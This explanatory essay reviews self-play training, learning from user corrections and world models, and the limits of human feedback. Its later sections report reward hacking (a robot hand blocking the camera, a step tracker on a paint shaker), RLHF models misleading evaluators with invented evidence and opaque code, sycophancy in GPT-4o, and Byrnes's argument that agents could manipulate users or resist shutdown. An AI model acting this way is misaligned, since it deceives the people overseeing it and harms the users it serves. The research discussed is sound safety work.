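In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model both propose programming problems and solve them. Suppose the model writes a program that drops the negative numbers from a list and adds the squares of the rest, and it chooses the input [3, −1, 2]. A computer runs the program to get the answer, 13. Because the model doesn't supply the answer, its mistakes about the program can't end up in the answer key.

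In one type of problem, the solver has to predict the output, 13, from the program and the input. In another, it receives the program and the output and has to find an input that produces that output. [2, 3] would be as good as the original input, because the program returns 13 for it too. In a third, the solver sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write a program that also works on hidden examples.

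Before accepting a proposed program, the computer checks that the program runs without errors, avoids certain risky software packages and gives the same output when run twice. The second run is meant to exclude programs with random results, but some still pass. For example, a program that prints the result of a coin flip has a 50% chance of passing.

The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's average success rate, and nothing if the attempts all succeed or all fail. With eight attempts, the rewards are:

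| Successes out of 8 | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0 |

One success pays the most, but a problem that hard will often produce no successes at all. If the solver succeeds with probability p, the proposer's average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)^8

This is highest, at 0.65, when p is about 26%, so the proposer does best with problems that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time.

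Chae and colleagues tried a reward that peaks at a 50% success rate, where a right-or-wrong result carries the most information. This reward lowered final accuracy by 2%. They also confirmed that the proposed problems became harder during training with the original reward.

The table compares Absolute Zero with models that other teams trained on human-written problems. All of them started from versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

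| Model | Human-written problems | Code | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero's starting model | none | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Absolute Zero | none | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| CodeR1 | 12,000 in code | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Oat-Zero | 8,500 in mathematics | 45.5 | 44.3 | 44.9 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 in mathematics | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

Absolute Zero gained 15 points in mathematics while practicing only on code. It also had the highest average score of the four models, but this is less impressive because the other three each practiced a single subject, and the two that practiced mathematics beat it at mathematics.

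Larger models gained more, with improvements of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. The starting model mattered too. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on human-written problems. The "zero" in the name refers only to the problems, since all of these models had already learned from human text and code.

### Problems that a computer can't answer

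*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of a model in turns, one to write mathematics problems in ordinary language and one to solve them. Running a program can't check the answers to such problems, so R-Zero treats the answer the solver gives most often as correct. It rewards the question writer most when about half of the solver's answers match that one. After three rounds, Qwen3-8B-Base had gained 3.81 points on general reasoning tests. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which builds on R-Zero's code, shows the solver's accuracy dropping sharply each time a new batch of harder questions arrives.

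Majority voting can mark a common mistake as correct. If five of eight attempts contain the same error, training reinforces it and discourages the correct answers. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for questions that several variants of the solver answer differently, and a penalty for repetition. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the other two models.

When the question writer and the solver have the same knowledge, the writer can't ask about anything the solver hasn't already had a chance to learn. *SPICE* (2025) addresses this by drawing problems from a large collection of documents and reports better results than self-play without documents.

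In Lu and colleagues' system, a proposer writes questions using a search engine. It starts from a known answer, such as the name "Dr. Will Boyd", searches for facts connected with it and turns them into a question. A solver then tries to answer from the documents that the proposer found, without searching. If it can't, the system discards the question.

The proposer could still exploit this check. If it had found five biographies, it could generate the question "Which person was born first?" This is easy to answer with the biographies at hand but impossible for someone searching the whole collection, because the question doesn't identify the five people. Lu and colleagues made such questions less likely to pass by mixing four unrelated documents into the check.

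This method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on seven question-answering tests from 41.5% to 49.5%. Without the document check, accuracy was 10.5 points lower on simple questions and 4.9 points lower on multi-step ones. Models that already had extensive search training gained only about 2 points. The method still used some human work, because the starting answers came from public datasets. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains search models without human-written questions or answers.

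### What happens without a filter

A self-play system decides both which problems to train on and how to reward the answers. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested the two decisions separately on a 4-billion-parameter model. One task was to predict the output of Python programs. The other used an artificial language with 15 operators, in which every valid program produces exactly one whole number.

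The filter accepted a Python program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. Some solvers earned a reward for the correct output. Others earned it for giving the same answer as their other attempts, so an answer shared by 12 of 16 attempts earned 0.75 whether or not it was right. The ranges in the table cover two ways of scoring the proposer.

| Filter | Solver's reward | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, small language |
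|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 14% | 53% |
| On | Correct output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | Correct output | under 1% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement | under 1% | 18–38% |

With the filter on, solvers improved even if their reward did not depend on the correct answer. Without it, every Python run collapsed. Solvers rewarded for agreement learned within about 200 steps to agree almost completely on answers that were almost always wrong. Solvers rewarded for correct outputs failed because the training pool filled with programs whose output could change from one run to the next. The small language has no such programs, and solvers rewarded for correct outputs in that language stayed close to their starting accuracy.

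Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tested can replace the filter. This holds for learning, since no unfiltered run clearly improved on either task, but in the small language the correct-output reward prevented collapse without the filter.

They call the collapse irreversible, though none of their runs restored the filter afterward. The collapse would probably last for solvers rewarded for agreement, because GRPO provides no learning signal once all 16 attempts earn the same reward.

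In Python, when the solver was rewarded for agreement, scoring the proposer against real outputs sped up the collapse. Pu and colleagues suggest that this proposer wrote cleaner problems, on which agreement was easier to reach. Results in the small language support this explanation less, because the run with that proposer ended at 38%, while the run whose proposer was scored against its own claimed outputs ended at 18%.

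When the filter let through 5% of the bad programs, accuracy on new Python problems barely changed, although the gap between agreement and correctness in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy was still 65% when the filter let through 20% of them, but only 0.4% when it let through 40%. This collapse did not show in the average over several kinds of programming tasks, which was still slightly above its starting value.

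Even with the strict filter, the model stopped improving after about 440 steps. It improved rapidly for the first 160 steps, then more slowly by practicing on old problems. By step 440, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems were entering the training pool. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding problems from outside.

### Environments that models write

SPADE, published in August 2026, goes beyond single problems. One model writes complete games in Python, often with many turns, and then plays them. It also writes a hint for each game. As the designer, it earns a reward based on

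average score with the hint − average score without it

With or without the hint, the model scores zero on an impossible game and well on a game it has mastered, so neither produces a gap. The hint raised the average score from 0 to 1 in a game about optical fibers and from 0.30 to 0.65 in an audio game. The full reward gives 40% of the weight to this gap and 60% to how close the model's success rate is to the range of 40% to 60%.

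The designer's instructions forbid hints that reveal the answer. Otherwise the designer could write a game of guessing a random number and put the number in the hint. This would produce a large gap but teach the player nothing.

To keep the games varied, Liu and colleagues gave the designer passages from 15,000 documents on mathematics and science. It could also look back at earlier games that had produced large gaps. They tested a model with 30 billion parameters on eight benchmarks that it had not trained on:

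| Source of the games | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 50.2 |
| RLVE's 400 hand-built environments | 53.0 |
| Fixed set written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| SPADE without documents | 53.5 |
| SPADE without earlier games | 53.2 |
| SPADE without earlier games or designer training | 40.5 |
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |

The full system did best. A designer that neither learned nor saw its earlier games left the model worse than it was with no training. Without documents, the designer at one point produced the same rotating maze 41 times in a row.

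The gains were largest on puzzles similar to the games. Scores on one set of mathematical puzzles rose from 45.0 to 63.3, while the score on the 2025 AIME rose only from 61.5 to 62.8. In a separate run, the designer wrote simulated software tools instead of games, and the model's score on a test of tool use rose from 62.0 to 75.9.

SPADE still wastes much of its effort. Even late in training, the player won between 20% and 80% of the time in only about a third of the games. With smaller models, hints often lowered the score. Liu and colleagues also note that the designer can't write an environment more complex than its underlying model can express.

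### Pretraining without human data

All of these systems start from a model trained on human text. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with two small networks with random parameters. One, the generator, writes programs for a universal Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Each program outputs a sequence of bytes, and the other network, the learner, trains to predict the next byte, just as a language model predicts the next token.

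The team first considered rewarding the generator for sequences that were hard to predict, but a program can make any sequence harder to predict by inserting random bytes, which contain nothing to learn. So they rewarded learning progress instead. They calculated how a new sequence would change the learner's parameters and compared this with how those parameters had changed since halfway through its training so far. A sequence earned a high reward if it built on what the learner had recently learned. Sequences the learner already predicted well would hardly change the parameters, and the changes from random bytes should point in unrelated directions.

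The generator found programs for recognizable mathematical sequences, including the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on), within 512 rounds. A sample of 164 million programs drawn without a trained generator included programs for arithmetic sequences but none for the Fibonacci numbers.

Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on natural data, including text, images, speech and music. Its loss fell predictably as they used more compute for self-play, although it never trained on this data. Training on programs drawn at random lowered the loss much more slowly. Training on an artificial grammar designed to resemble the structure of language gave better results than self-play did on text and code, but worse results on images, music and speech.

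To explain the results, the team splits the data term of the standard scaling law in two:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

D_c is the amount of information about a particular world, such as who wrote *A Room of One's Own*. D_u is the amount of general structure, such as copying, repetition and nesting. Self-play can increase only D_u, so the loss on human text can't fall below a floor set by the missing facts. The experiments don't directly test this proposed explanation.

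The models had fewer than 25 million parameters, and the team used natural text and DNA to choose the training settings. The results therefore don't show that self-play could replace human text in training a large model. Cowsik and colleagues see it more as a possible supplement, and suggest trying it on models after ordinary pretraining.

### Telling novelty from noise

Some researchers want systems that never run out of new problems, so they use open-ended search, which rewards novelty as well as success. POET, from 2019, evolved new terrains together with the agents that had to cross them. In OMNI-EPIC, from 2024, language models write environments as code, and a separate model filters out the uninteresting ones.

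Novelty is hard to reward because random noise is always new. A system rewarded only for difference could produce long strings of random bytes forever. Liu and colleagues cite work in which models learned to exploit explicit rewards for diversity, and in which outside documents kept problems varied the longest.

Models prompted without examples also produce less variety than the number of tasks suggests. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had several models write 1,000 tasks each and estimated how many distinct kinds each set contained. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 produced the equivalent of about 12 kinds. The best method of prompting with existing tasks produced about 29, more than the 20 in the existing set.

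Learning progress is a better guide than difference, because the learner can't keep improving at predicting noise. But it doesn't measure usefulness either. A model could make steady progress on an endless series of puzzles that help with nothing else. Both SPADE and the zero-data experiment needed outside tests, chosen by people, to measure whether their training was useful.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-improvement works best where the checks are strongest. It treats choosing what is worth checking as a separate problem that better checkers don't solve. Yu and colleagues point out that in creative writing or scientific hypotheses, a proposer doesn't even have a reliable success rate for judging whether a task is too easy or too hard.

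## What can be learned from the world, where no exact check exists?

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to book a flight that arrives in time for a meeting. The agent enters a name, a date and a destination in a booking form and clicks a button, and the page changes to a confirmation. Observing that change gives the agent experience but no reward to learn from, because nothing on the page shows whether the name matches the passport, whether the flight lands early enough, or whether the user would have paid more to avoid a stopover.

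In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out that agents in everyday use normally have no exact check, because no program can judge whether a change served the user's purpose. They instead look at what the user does next. If the agent enters the wrong date and the user corrects it before paying, the correction shows both that the agent made a mistake and what it should have entered, whereas a reward of 0 would show only the mistake.

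### Learning from users' corrections

Dong and colleagues tested this idea at Tencent Cloud on code completion, where a model suggests code to insert at a programmer's cursor. Suppose the model suggests multiplying a price by a quantity, and the programmer changes the line to also subtract a discount. The final line contains a fact about the company's pricing that the model could not have learned from public code.

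The system records the text on both sides of the cursor. When the programmer moves to another file or edits the surrounding text, the system treats whatever now fills the gap between them as the correct completion. One language model trims this to the short piece the programmer needed at that moment, and another filters out faulty code and passwords. The completion model then learns to predict the result as it would any other text.

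Over 10,000 people used the product each day and made an average of 273 requests each, or about 2.7 million in all. The main training set contained 50,000 examples, less than 2% of one day's requests. Over five months, as the team improved the method, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside the company, it rose from 25.01% to 37.55%.

The acceptance rate is an imperfect measure, because a model can raise it by making no suggestion when it is unsure, and some of the training examples taught it to do so. But the share of all code that came from the model also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3% inside the company and from 36.05% to 40.58% outside, so withholding suggestions can't explain the whole gain. The five-month comparison is between different periods, so changes in the programmers' work may also have contributed.

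Users' final versions can be wrong. Dong and colleagues warn that a programmer may leave a quick fix in place, which the model would then learn as correct. In longer projects, it is hard to tell after weeks of work which of the agent's suggestions led to the final result. The model also still learns from text that a person wrote or approved. Deployment gives developers access to unpublished human knowledge, but this experiment doesn't show a model surpassing its users.

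### Consequences without a reward

An agent can also learn from the results of its actions, even when nobody corrects it. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) start with expert demonstrations of a task. At each step, the agent tries several actions of its own and records what happens. If it enters an invalid date on a travel website, for example, it gets an error message.

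The team used these results in two ways. In implicit world modeling, the model learns to predict what will follow an action, such as an error message, before it learns to imitate the expert. In self-reflection, the model compares the results of its own action and the expert's, then explains why the expert's was better. In one shopping task with a $20 limit, the expert chooses a $15 blue shirt and the model tries a $30 red one. The model explains that the red shirt costs too much, and it learns to produce this reasoning followed by the expert's choice.

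The table shows success rates for Llama 3.1 8B on five of the eight benchmarks.

| Task | Imitation only | Implicit world modeling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| Science experiments (ScienceWorld) | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| Travel planning (TravelPlanner) | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
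| General web tasks (WebArena-Lite) | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

Both methods beat imitation on all eight benchmarks, for all three models tested. In the shopping task, they did better with an eighth of the demonstrations than imitation did with all of them. The model needed to see the consequences of actions. When it trained on explanations it had written without observing any results, its success at shopping fell from 47.3% to 25.0%.

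Zhang and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning on three benchmarks that do provide a reward. Models that had started with early experience performed better afterward than those that had started with imitation alone.

The method still depends on experts. An error message reveals an invalid date, but a valid booking for the wrong day looks like a success. Only the expert's example shows that another date was better. The agent must also be able to return to the same page to try each alternative, which is easy on a practice website but not after the agent has paid for a ticket.

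### Learned world models

An agent can avoid some real mistakes by first trying its actions in a world model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to act as world models for text-based tasks. The world model takes the history of a task and the agent's next action, then predicts what the agent would see next and whether the task would be complete.

The team tested a world model with 7 billion parameters by having seven agents carry out tasks inside it, then repeating the same actions in the "real" environments, which were themselves programs. The last two columns give the agents' average success rates.

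| Environment | Next observation exactly right | Working in the real environment | Repeating actions from the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| ScienceWorld | 98.6% | 45.4% | 41.1% |
| TextWorld, a text adventure | 70.6% | 99.5% | 91.6% |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 30.2% | 20.1% |

Small errors add up over a long task. If each prediction is right 98.6% of the time and errors are independent, a 30-step run has a 66% chance of having no mistakes. The agents did better than this suggests because many errors are harmless. In TextWorld, for instance, a prediction can describe the right situation in different words and still count as wrong.

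The world model did worst in the online shop, where it had to generate search results for a huge range of products. The actions that GPT-4o chose in the simulation worked only 56% as often as those it chose in the real shop. When the team gave the world model real search results to start from, they worked almost as often.

World models also perform poorly on behavior that is missing from their training data. When a ScienceWorld model was trained only on GPT-4o's runs, the weaker GPT-4o-mini's actions succeeded about half as often in simulation as in the real environment. Training on the same number of runs from four different agents raised that ratio to 81%. An agent that discovers an unusual strategy could run into the same problem, since the world model's training data would contain nothing like it.

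Simulated experience can still be useful for training. Li and colleagues trained one agent on 1,000 successful runs from ScienceWorld and another on 1,000 from the world model, and the two performed equally well. Training on both sets together worked better than training on either alone. But the world model was trained on about 40,000 real runs, so the simulated runs added to real experience but still depended on it.

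In Sequoia Capital's podcast, Khurram Javed argues that agents should learn their own simulators, because they can then correct those simulators from further experience. When engineers build a simulator for self-driving cars, people have to notice and fix each difference from real roads.

### Experience from a laboratory

A world model can't settle whether a newly designed protein will attach to its target. Somebody has to make the protein and test it.

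The results of such tests could be good training material. If 10% of an AI system's designs bound to their targets, each result would carry about half a bit of information. A group of 16 designs would have about an 81% chance of including both successes and failures, which GRPO requires to learn from a group.

The obstacle is running enough tests. A laboratory that tested 1,000 proteins a week would need about a century to match R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts. Each test also uses materials, equipment and staff time, even when the design fails.

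Speeding up the earlier stages of research doesn't remove this limit. If AI doubles the number of designs a team produces but its laboratory can test no more than before, the untested designs pile up.

Measurements can also be wrong. Suppose 10% of designs bind, and a test detects 90% of those but gives a positive result for 5% of the rest. A third of the positive results would be false, and training would reward those designs too. Repeating the test would remove many of these errors but take more laboratory time.

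Some results take years to arrive. A protein that binds its target may still be useless or harmful as a medicine, and only trials in patients can show that. Silver and Sutton suggest that such delays could be a "natural brake" on how fast AI improves itself. The delays would not slow mathematics or programming in the same way, because computers can check much of that work quickly.

Other experiments cause irreversible harm. AlphaZero could learn by losing millions of games, but a medical system can't learn the right dose by giving patients the wrong ones. A world model can help by predicting the result before the agent acts. Li and colleagues tried this in the online shop, where a purchase is final. The agent completed a purchase only if the world model predicted success.

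With up to four such checks, GPT-5's success rate rose from 51.0% to 53.8%, but with up to 50 it was only 51.5%. GPT-4o's rate rose more, from 29.4% to 36.7% with up to 50 checks. The world model's training data included failed purchases, which helped it recognize bad ones, but nobody could deliberately collect the same kind of data on fatal doses.

### Learning without restarts

Most reinforcement learning takes place in episodes, such as a game or a mathematics problem, after which everything starts again. A health assistant that follows someone for years would instead learn from one long stream of events. *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) tested the effect of removing the breaks between episodes in simple games such as Catch, in which the player moves a paddle to catch a falling ball.

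A2C, a standard learning algorithm, scored 0.996 on a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 1. When Luo hid the signal that marks the end of each episode, the score fell to 0.0007, although the game still restarted as before. An artificial signal every 29 steps brought the score back to 0.992, so the algorithm had depended on a signal marking where each episode ended.

Other algorithms did much better. In a version of Catch that never restarts, Disco103, a learning rule that a machine discovered, scored 0.939, and an older algorithm called DQN scored 0.769. In another continuous game, DQN did better than Disco103. These results show that long streams can make a standard method fail, but the games are too small to show how well the better methods would work over years of real events.

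In a long stream, the agent may also never meet the same situation twice. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) had one model study another's attempts at a few tasks and write general advice for future tasks of the same kind. Reinforcement learning improved the model's advice on most of the task types held back for testing. But during training, the team scored each piece of advice by replaying the same tasks, so the method still needs an environment where events can be repeated.

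### Letting users revise the reward

Many real-world measurements could serve as rewards, including heart rate, exam results, profit and carbon dioxide levels. No single measurement captures everything a user wants, so Silver and Sutton propose a reward function that combines measurements according to the user's goal and changes when the user is dissatisfied.

For a user who wants to get fitter, a simple version might be

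reward = a × hours of sleep + b × steps taken − c × resting heart rate

The numbers a, b and c determine how much each measurement counts. The assistant learns which advice increases the reward, and the user occasionally reports how satisfied they are. If the assistant persuades the user to walk 20,000 steps a day and the user complains of sore knees, the system reduces b. (Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network, which could combine the measurements in more complicated ways.)

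Learning therefore happens at two levels. The assistant changes its advice to increase the reward, while the reward function changes to increase the user's satisfaction. A small amount of human feedback could guide a lot of learning. For example, a device that measured heart rate every minute would supply 10,080 readings between weekly reports from the user.

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that this would not make a powerful agent safe. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he gives examples of how an agent could improve each measurement without achieving the user's goal. An agent rewarded for recorded steps could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker. One rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. If the reward also included the user's satisfaction, the agent could manipulate that too, by pressuring the user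 into giving good reports.

Byrnes does not think the second level solves this. If every available combination of measurements rewards some dangerous behavior, a better way of choosing among them won't help.

Silver and Sutton anticipate part of this objection. They consider an AI that turns the whole world into paperclips, and reply that the system could change its reward at the first signs of human concern. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise those goals when someone exploits them, but acknowledge that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

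Byrnes agrees that this kind of correction works today. Developers can switch off a misbehaving agent, change its reward and try again. He expects this to fail once an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction and hide its behavior or stop anyone from switching it off. Rewarding only short-term results might reduce the danger, but it would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

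The paint shaker example shows that a physical measurement can be as easy to fool as a person who rates answers. Revising the reward is a reasonable fix if the user notices the problem in time, the damage is reversible and the agent can't control the feedback. It works poorly for slow or hidden harm, since advice that damages someone's heart over ten years could earn good reports throughout.

Byrnes's prediction of catastrophe also requires an agent that is both able and motivated to escape correction. He supports the prediction with examples and analogies, not with experiments on such an agent. But Silver and Sutton have only sketched their safeguard, without specifying a full reward function or testing one, so their reply gives little reason for confidence that it would work on highly capable agents.

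The two sides also differ over what would be lost without human text. Byrnes thinks that today's chatbots usually behave decently because they learned from text how people behave, and that an agent trained from scratch would not learn to behave this way. If he is right, an agent trained without human text would need another source of good behavior as well as knowledge.

### What the new companies have announced

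Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, intends to do without human-written text. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe its planned "superlearner" as a system that discovers all knowledge from its own experience, starting with basic motor skills, with no pretraining. They work for Sequoia, one of the company's main investors. The plan goes further than Silver's essay with Sutton, in which they hoped to combine learning from experience with the breadth that models get from human data.

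Kahn reports that Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest first funding round ever in Europe. By September it had hired six people it calls cofounders, three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. NVIDIA is helping it design computer systems for large-scale reinforcement learning, and Google Cloud is supplying computing power. These announcements include no research results. FutureSearch, a forecasting group, calls the company a "pre-product research lab".

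Sutton and Javed's company, Oak Lab, wants to build a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts. On Sequoia Capital's podcast, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with methods related to his earlier research. The system is still only a target. So far, the measured gains in learning from the world come from much narrower systems, such as Tencent's code completion.

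## How well can people judge work beyond their own ability?

No program can check whether a letter will persuade a landlord to repair the heating. For tasks like writing such a letter, developers usually have people compare responses and train the model to write the kind those people prefer. This works only if people can tell which response is better, and that becomes harder as models take on work those people couldn't do themselves.

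### From comparisons to a reward

Suppose a model writes two letters to the landlord, A and B, and a rater prefers A. Developers collect thousands of such choices and train a reward model to predict them. The reward model gives each response a score, r, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)/β))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, in the form used in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). β measures how noisy the choices are. If A scores 2, B scores 1 and β is 1, the formula predicts that raters will choose A 73% of the time. If β is 2, the figure falls to 62%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same predictions, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores.

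The loss works as it does in pretraining. It is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the rater chose A, and 1.31 if the rater chose B. After training, the reward model replaces the rater. The language model writes new letters, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring letters more likely. Developers can score millions of responses this way without asking anyone again, but any mistake the reward model learned from the raters affects all of those scores.

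### Why raters make mistakes

A rater who has one minute to judge a letter may miss that it asks for repairs to the wrong apartment. More time would solve that. A lawyer could tell whether the statute cited in the letter applies, but a rater who knows no housing law couldn't, even with more time.

Appearance can mislead even careful raters. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. Raters also have to judge work before seeing its results. Even the best lawyer, choosing between two letters to a landlord, has to predict how the landlord will respond, because the landlord hasn't read either one yet.

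### Is human judgment a ceiling?

Silver and Sutton argue that training a system on human raters' prejudgments usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on its performance, because raters may undervalue its best strategies. For example, in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, some professional commentators at first took its 37th move for a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. If AlphaGo's training had depended on those first impressions, it would have learned to avoid the move.

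Recognizing a good answer is often easier than producing one. Finding the factors of 8,633 takes some work, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human comparisons of short video clips, and the rater didn't need to know how to control the robot's joints.

Choosing the best of many responses can also raise quality a lot. If the quality of a model's responses follows a normal distribution, the best of 100 is on average 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. The judge doesn't have to be right every time. Aouad and colleagues analyze a case in which a noisy judge compares every pair of responses in a set, and the response that wins most often is selected. As the set grows, the expected difference in quality between the selected response and the best one shrinks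 to zero, because random mistakes cancel out.

Raters' mistakes don't cancel out when they are all in the same direction. If raters favor confident letters, more comparisons only teach the reward model that preference more precisely. In another of the 2017 experiments, a robotic hand meant to grasp a ball learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so it only appeared to be holding it.

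The reply also fails when checking an answer takes nearly as much work as producing it, as with a summary of a long book that the rater hasn't read. It fails, too, when the evidence doesn't exist yet. The commentators could appreciate AlphaGo's move after seeing the rest of the game, but nobody can tell from a new drug's formula whether it is safe.

Human feedback can train a model to do work its raters couldn't do themselves, but it can't reliably improve the model beyond the point where raters can tell better work from worse. The limit Silver and Sutton describe applies where raters share a bias or where the quality of the work shows only in its consequences, but it is much weaker where people can check the finished work.

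### When the score rises and quality falls

Even good raters can't prevent every problem, because the language model learns from the reward model and not directly from them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), researchers at OpenAI measured what happens when a model is trained too hard to raise the reward model's score. Paying people to judge every stage of training would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people.

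Researchers used a "gold" reward model to pick the better response in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to measure the true quality of the results.

They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks its favorite. In both cases, they measured how far the responses had moved from those of the starting model with a distance d, the square root of a standard measure called KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling,

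d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The true reward, measured from the starting model's average, followed these formulas:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β, which is unrelated to the β in the Bradley–Terry formula, describes how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back down. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n sampling would give these results:

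| Responses to choose from, n | Distance, d | True reward, R |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 1 million | 3.58 | 1.02 |
| 1 billion | 4.44 | 0.50 |

Quality peaks at d = α/(2β), or 2.5 in this example, and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

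Random error explains only part of this. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus noise that varies just as much. Picking the highest score then partly means picking lucky noise, so quality would rise only half as much as the score, but it would still rise.

Quality falls only if the proxy becomes less reliable as the responses change. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. Longer responses may always have been better in the proxy's training data, so the proxy scores them higher. Optimization then produces responses longer than any in that data, and the score keeps rising even though the extra words no longer help. In other experiments, the team had seen optimized models write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

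Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Penalizing the language model for moving away from its starting point had the same effect on true quality as stopping early. Gao and colleagues calculated that collecting fresh comparisons during training should help, but they did not test this.

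*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not eliminate overoptimization.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the 2022 setup with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and as many as 300,000 comparisons. They found that the improvement in true reward is roughly proportional to

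√(min(ln M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. Once comparisons are the limiting factor, more of them help very slowly. Starting from 300,000, a 10% larger improvement would take about 14 times as many. The formula also implies that developers should let a model move further from its starting point only as the logarithm of the number of comparisons grows.

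In both studies, the gold model's choices were correct by definition, apart from random noise that Aouad and colleagues added in some runs. Real raters can be wrong in ways that the language model learns to exploit.

### When people accept more wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested this with real evaluators and two tasks. In the reading task, a model received a question about a passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or 4,000 words, so to read one in full they would have had to read more than five times as fast as most people do. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run tests.

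The team recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. They judged responses to 250 questions per task from 7-billion-parameter models before and after reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted and the share of all their judgments that were mistaken.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted | Mistaken judgments |
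|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models barely became more accurate, but people approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

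The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when defending a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain why they missed the faults.

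When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The flawed reward therefore caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

The programming result needs some caution, because its reward didn't come from people. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. The experiment shows what happens when a reward misses the same errors as the evaluators. The study also used small models and short time limits, so it doesn't show how often programs would fool specialists who had a whole day.

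Flattery has caused a similar problem in a widely used product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it because the model had become too eager to please, even endorsing users' bad ideas. The company traced this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had done well in a trial with users, but some expert testers had said that something felt slightly off.

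### Expert review under strain

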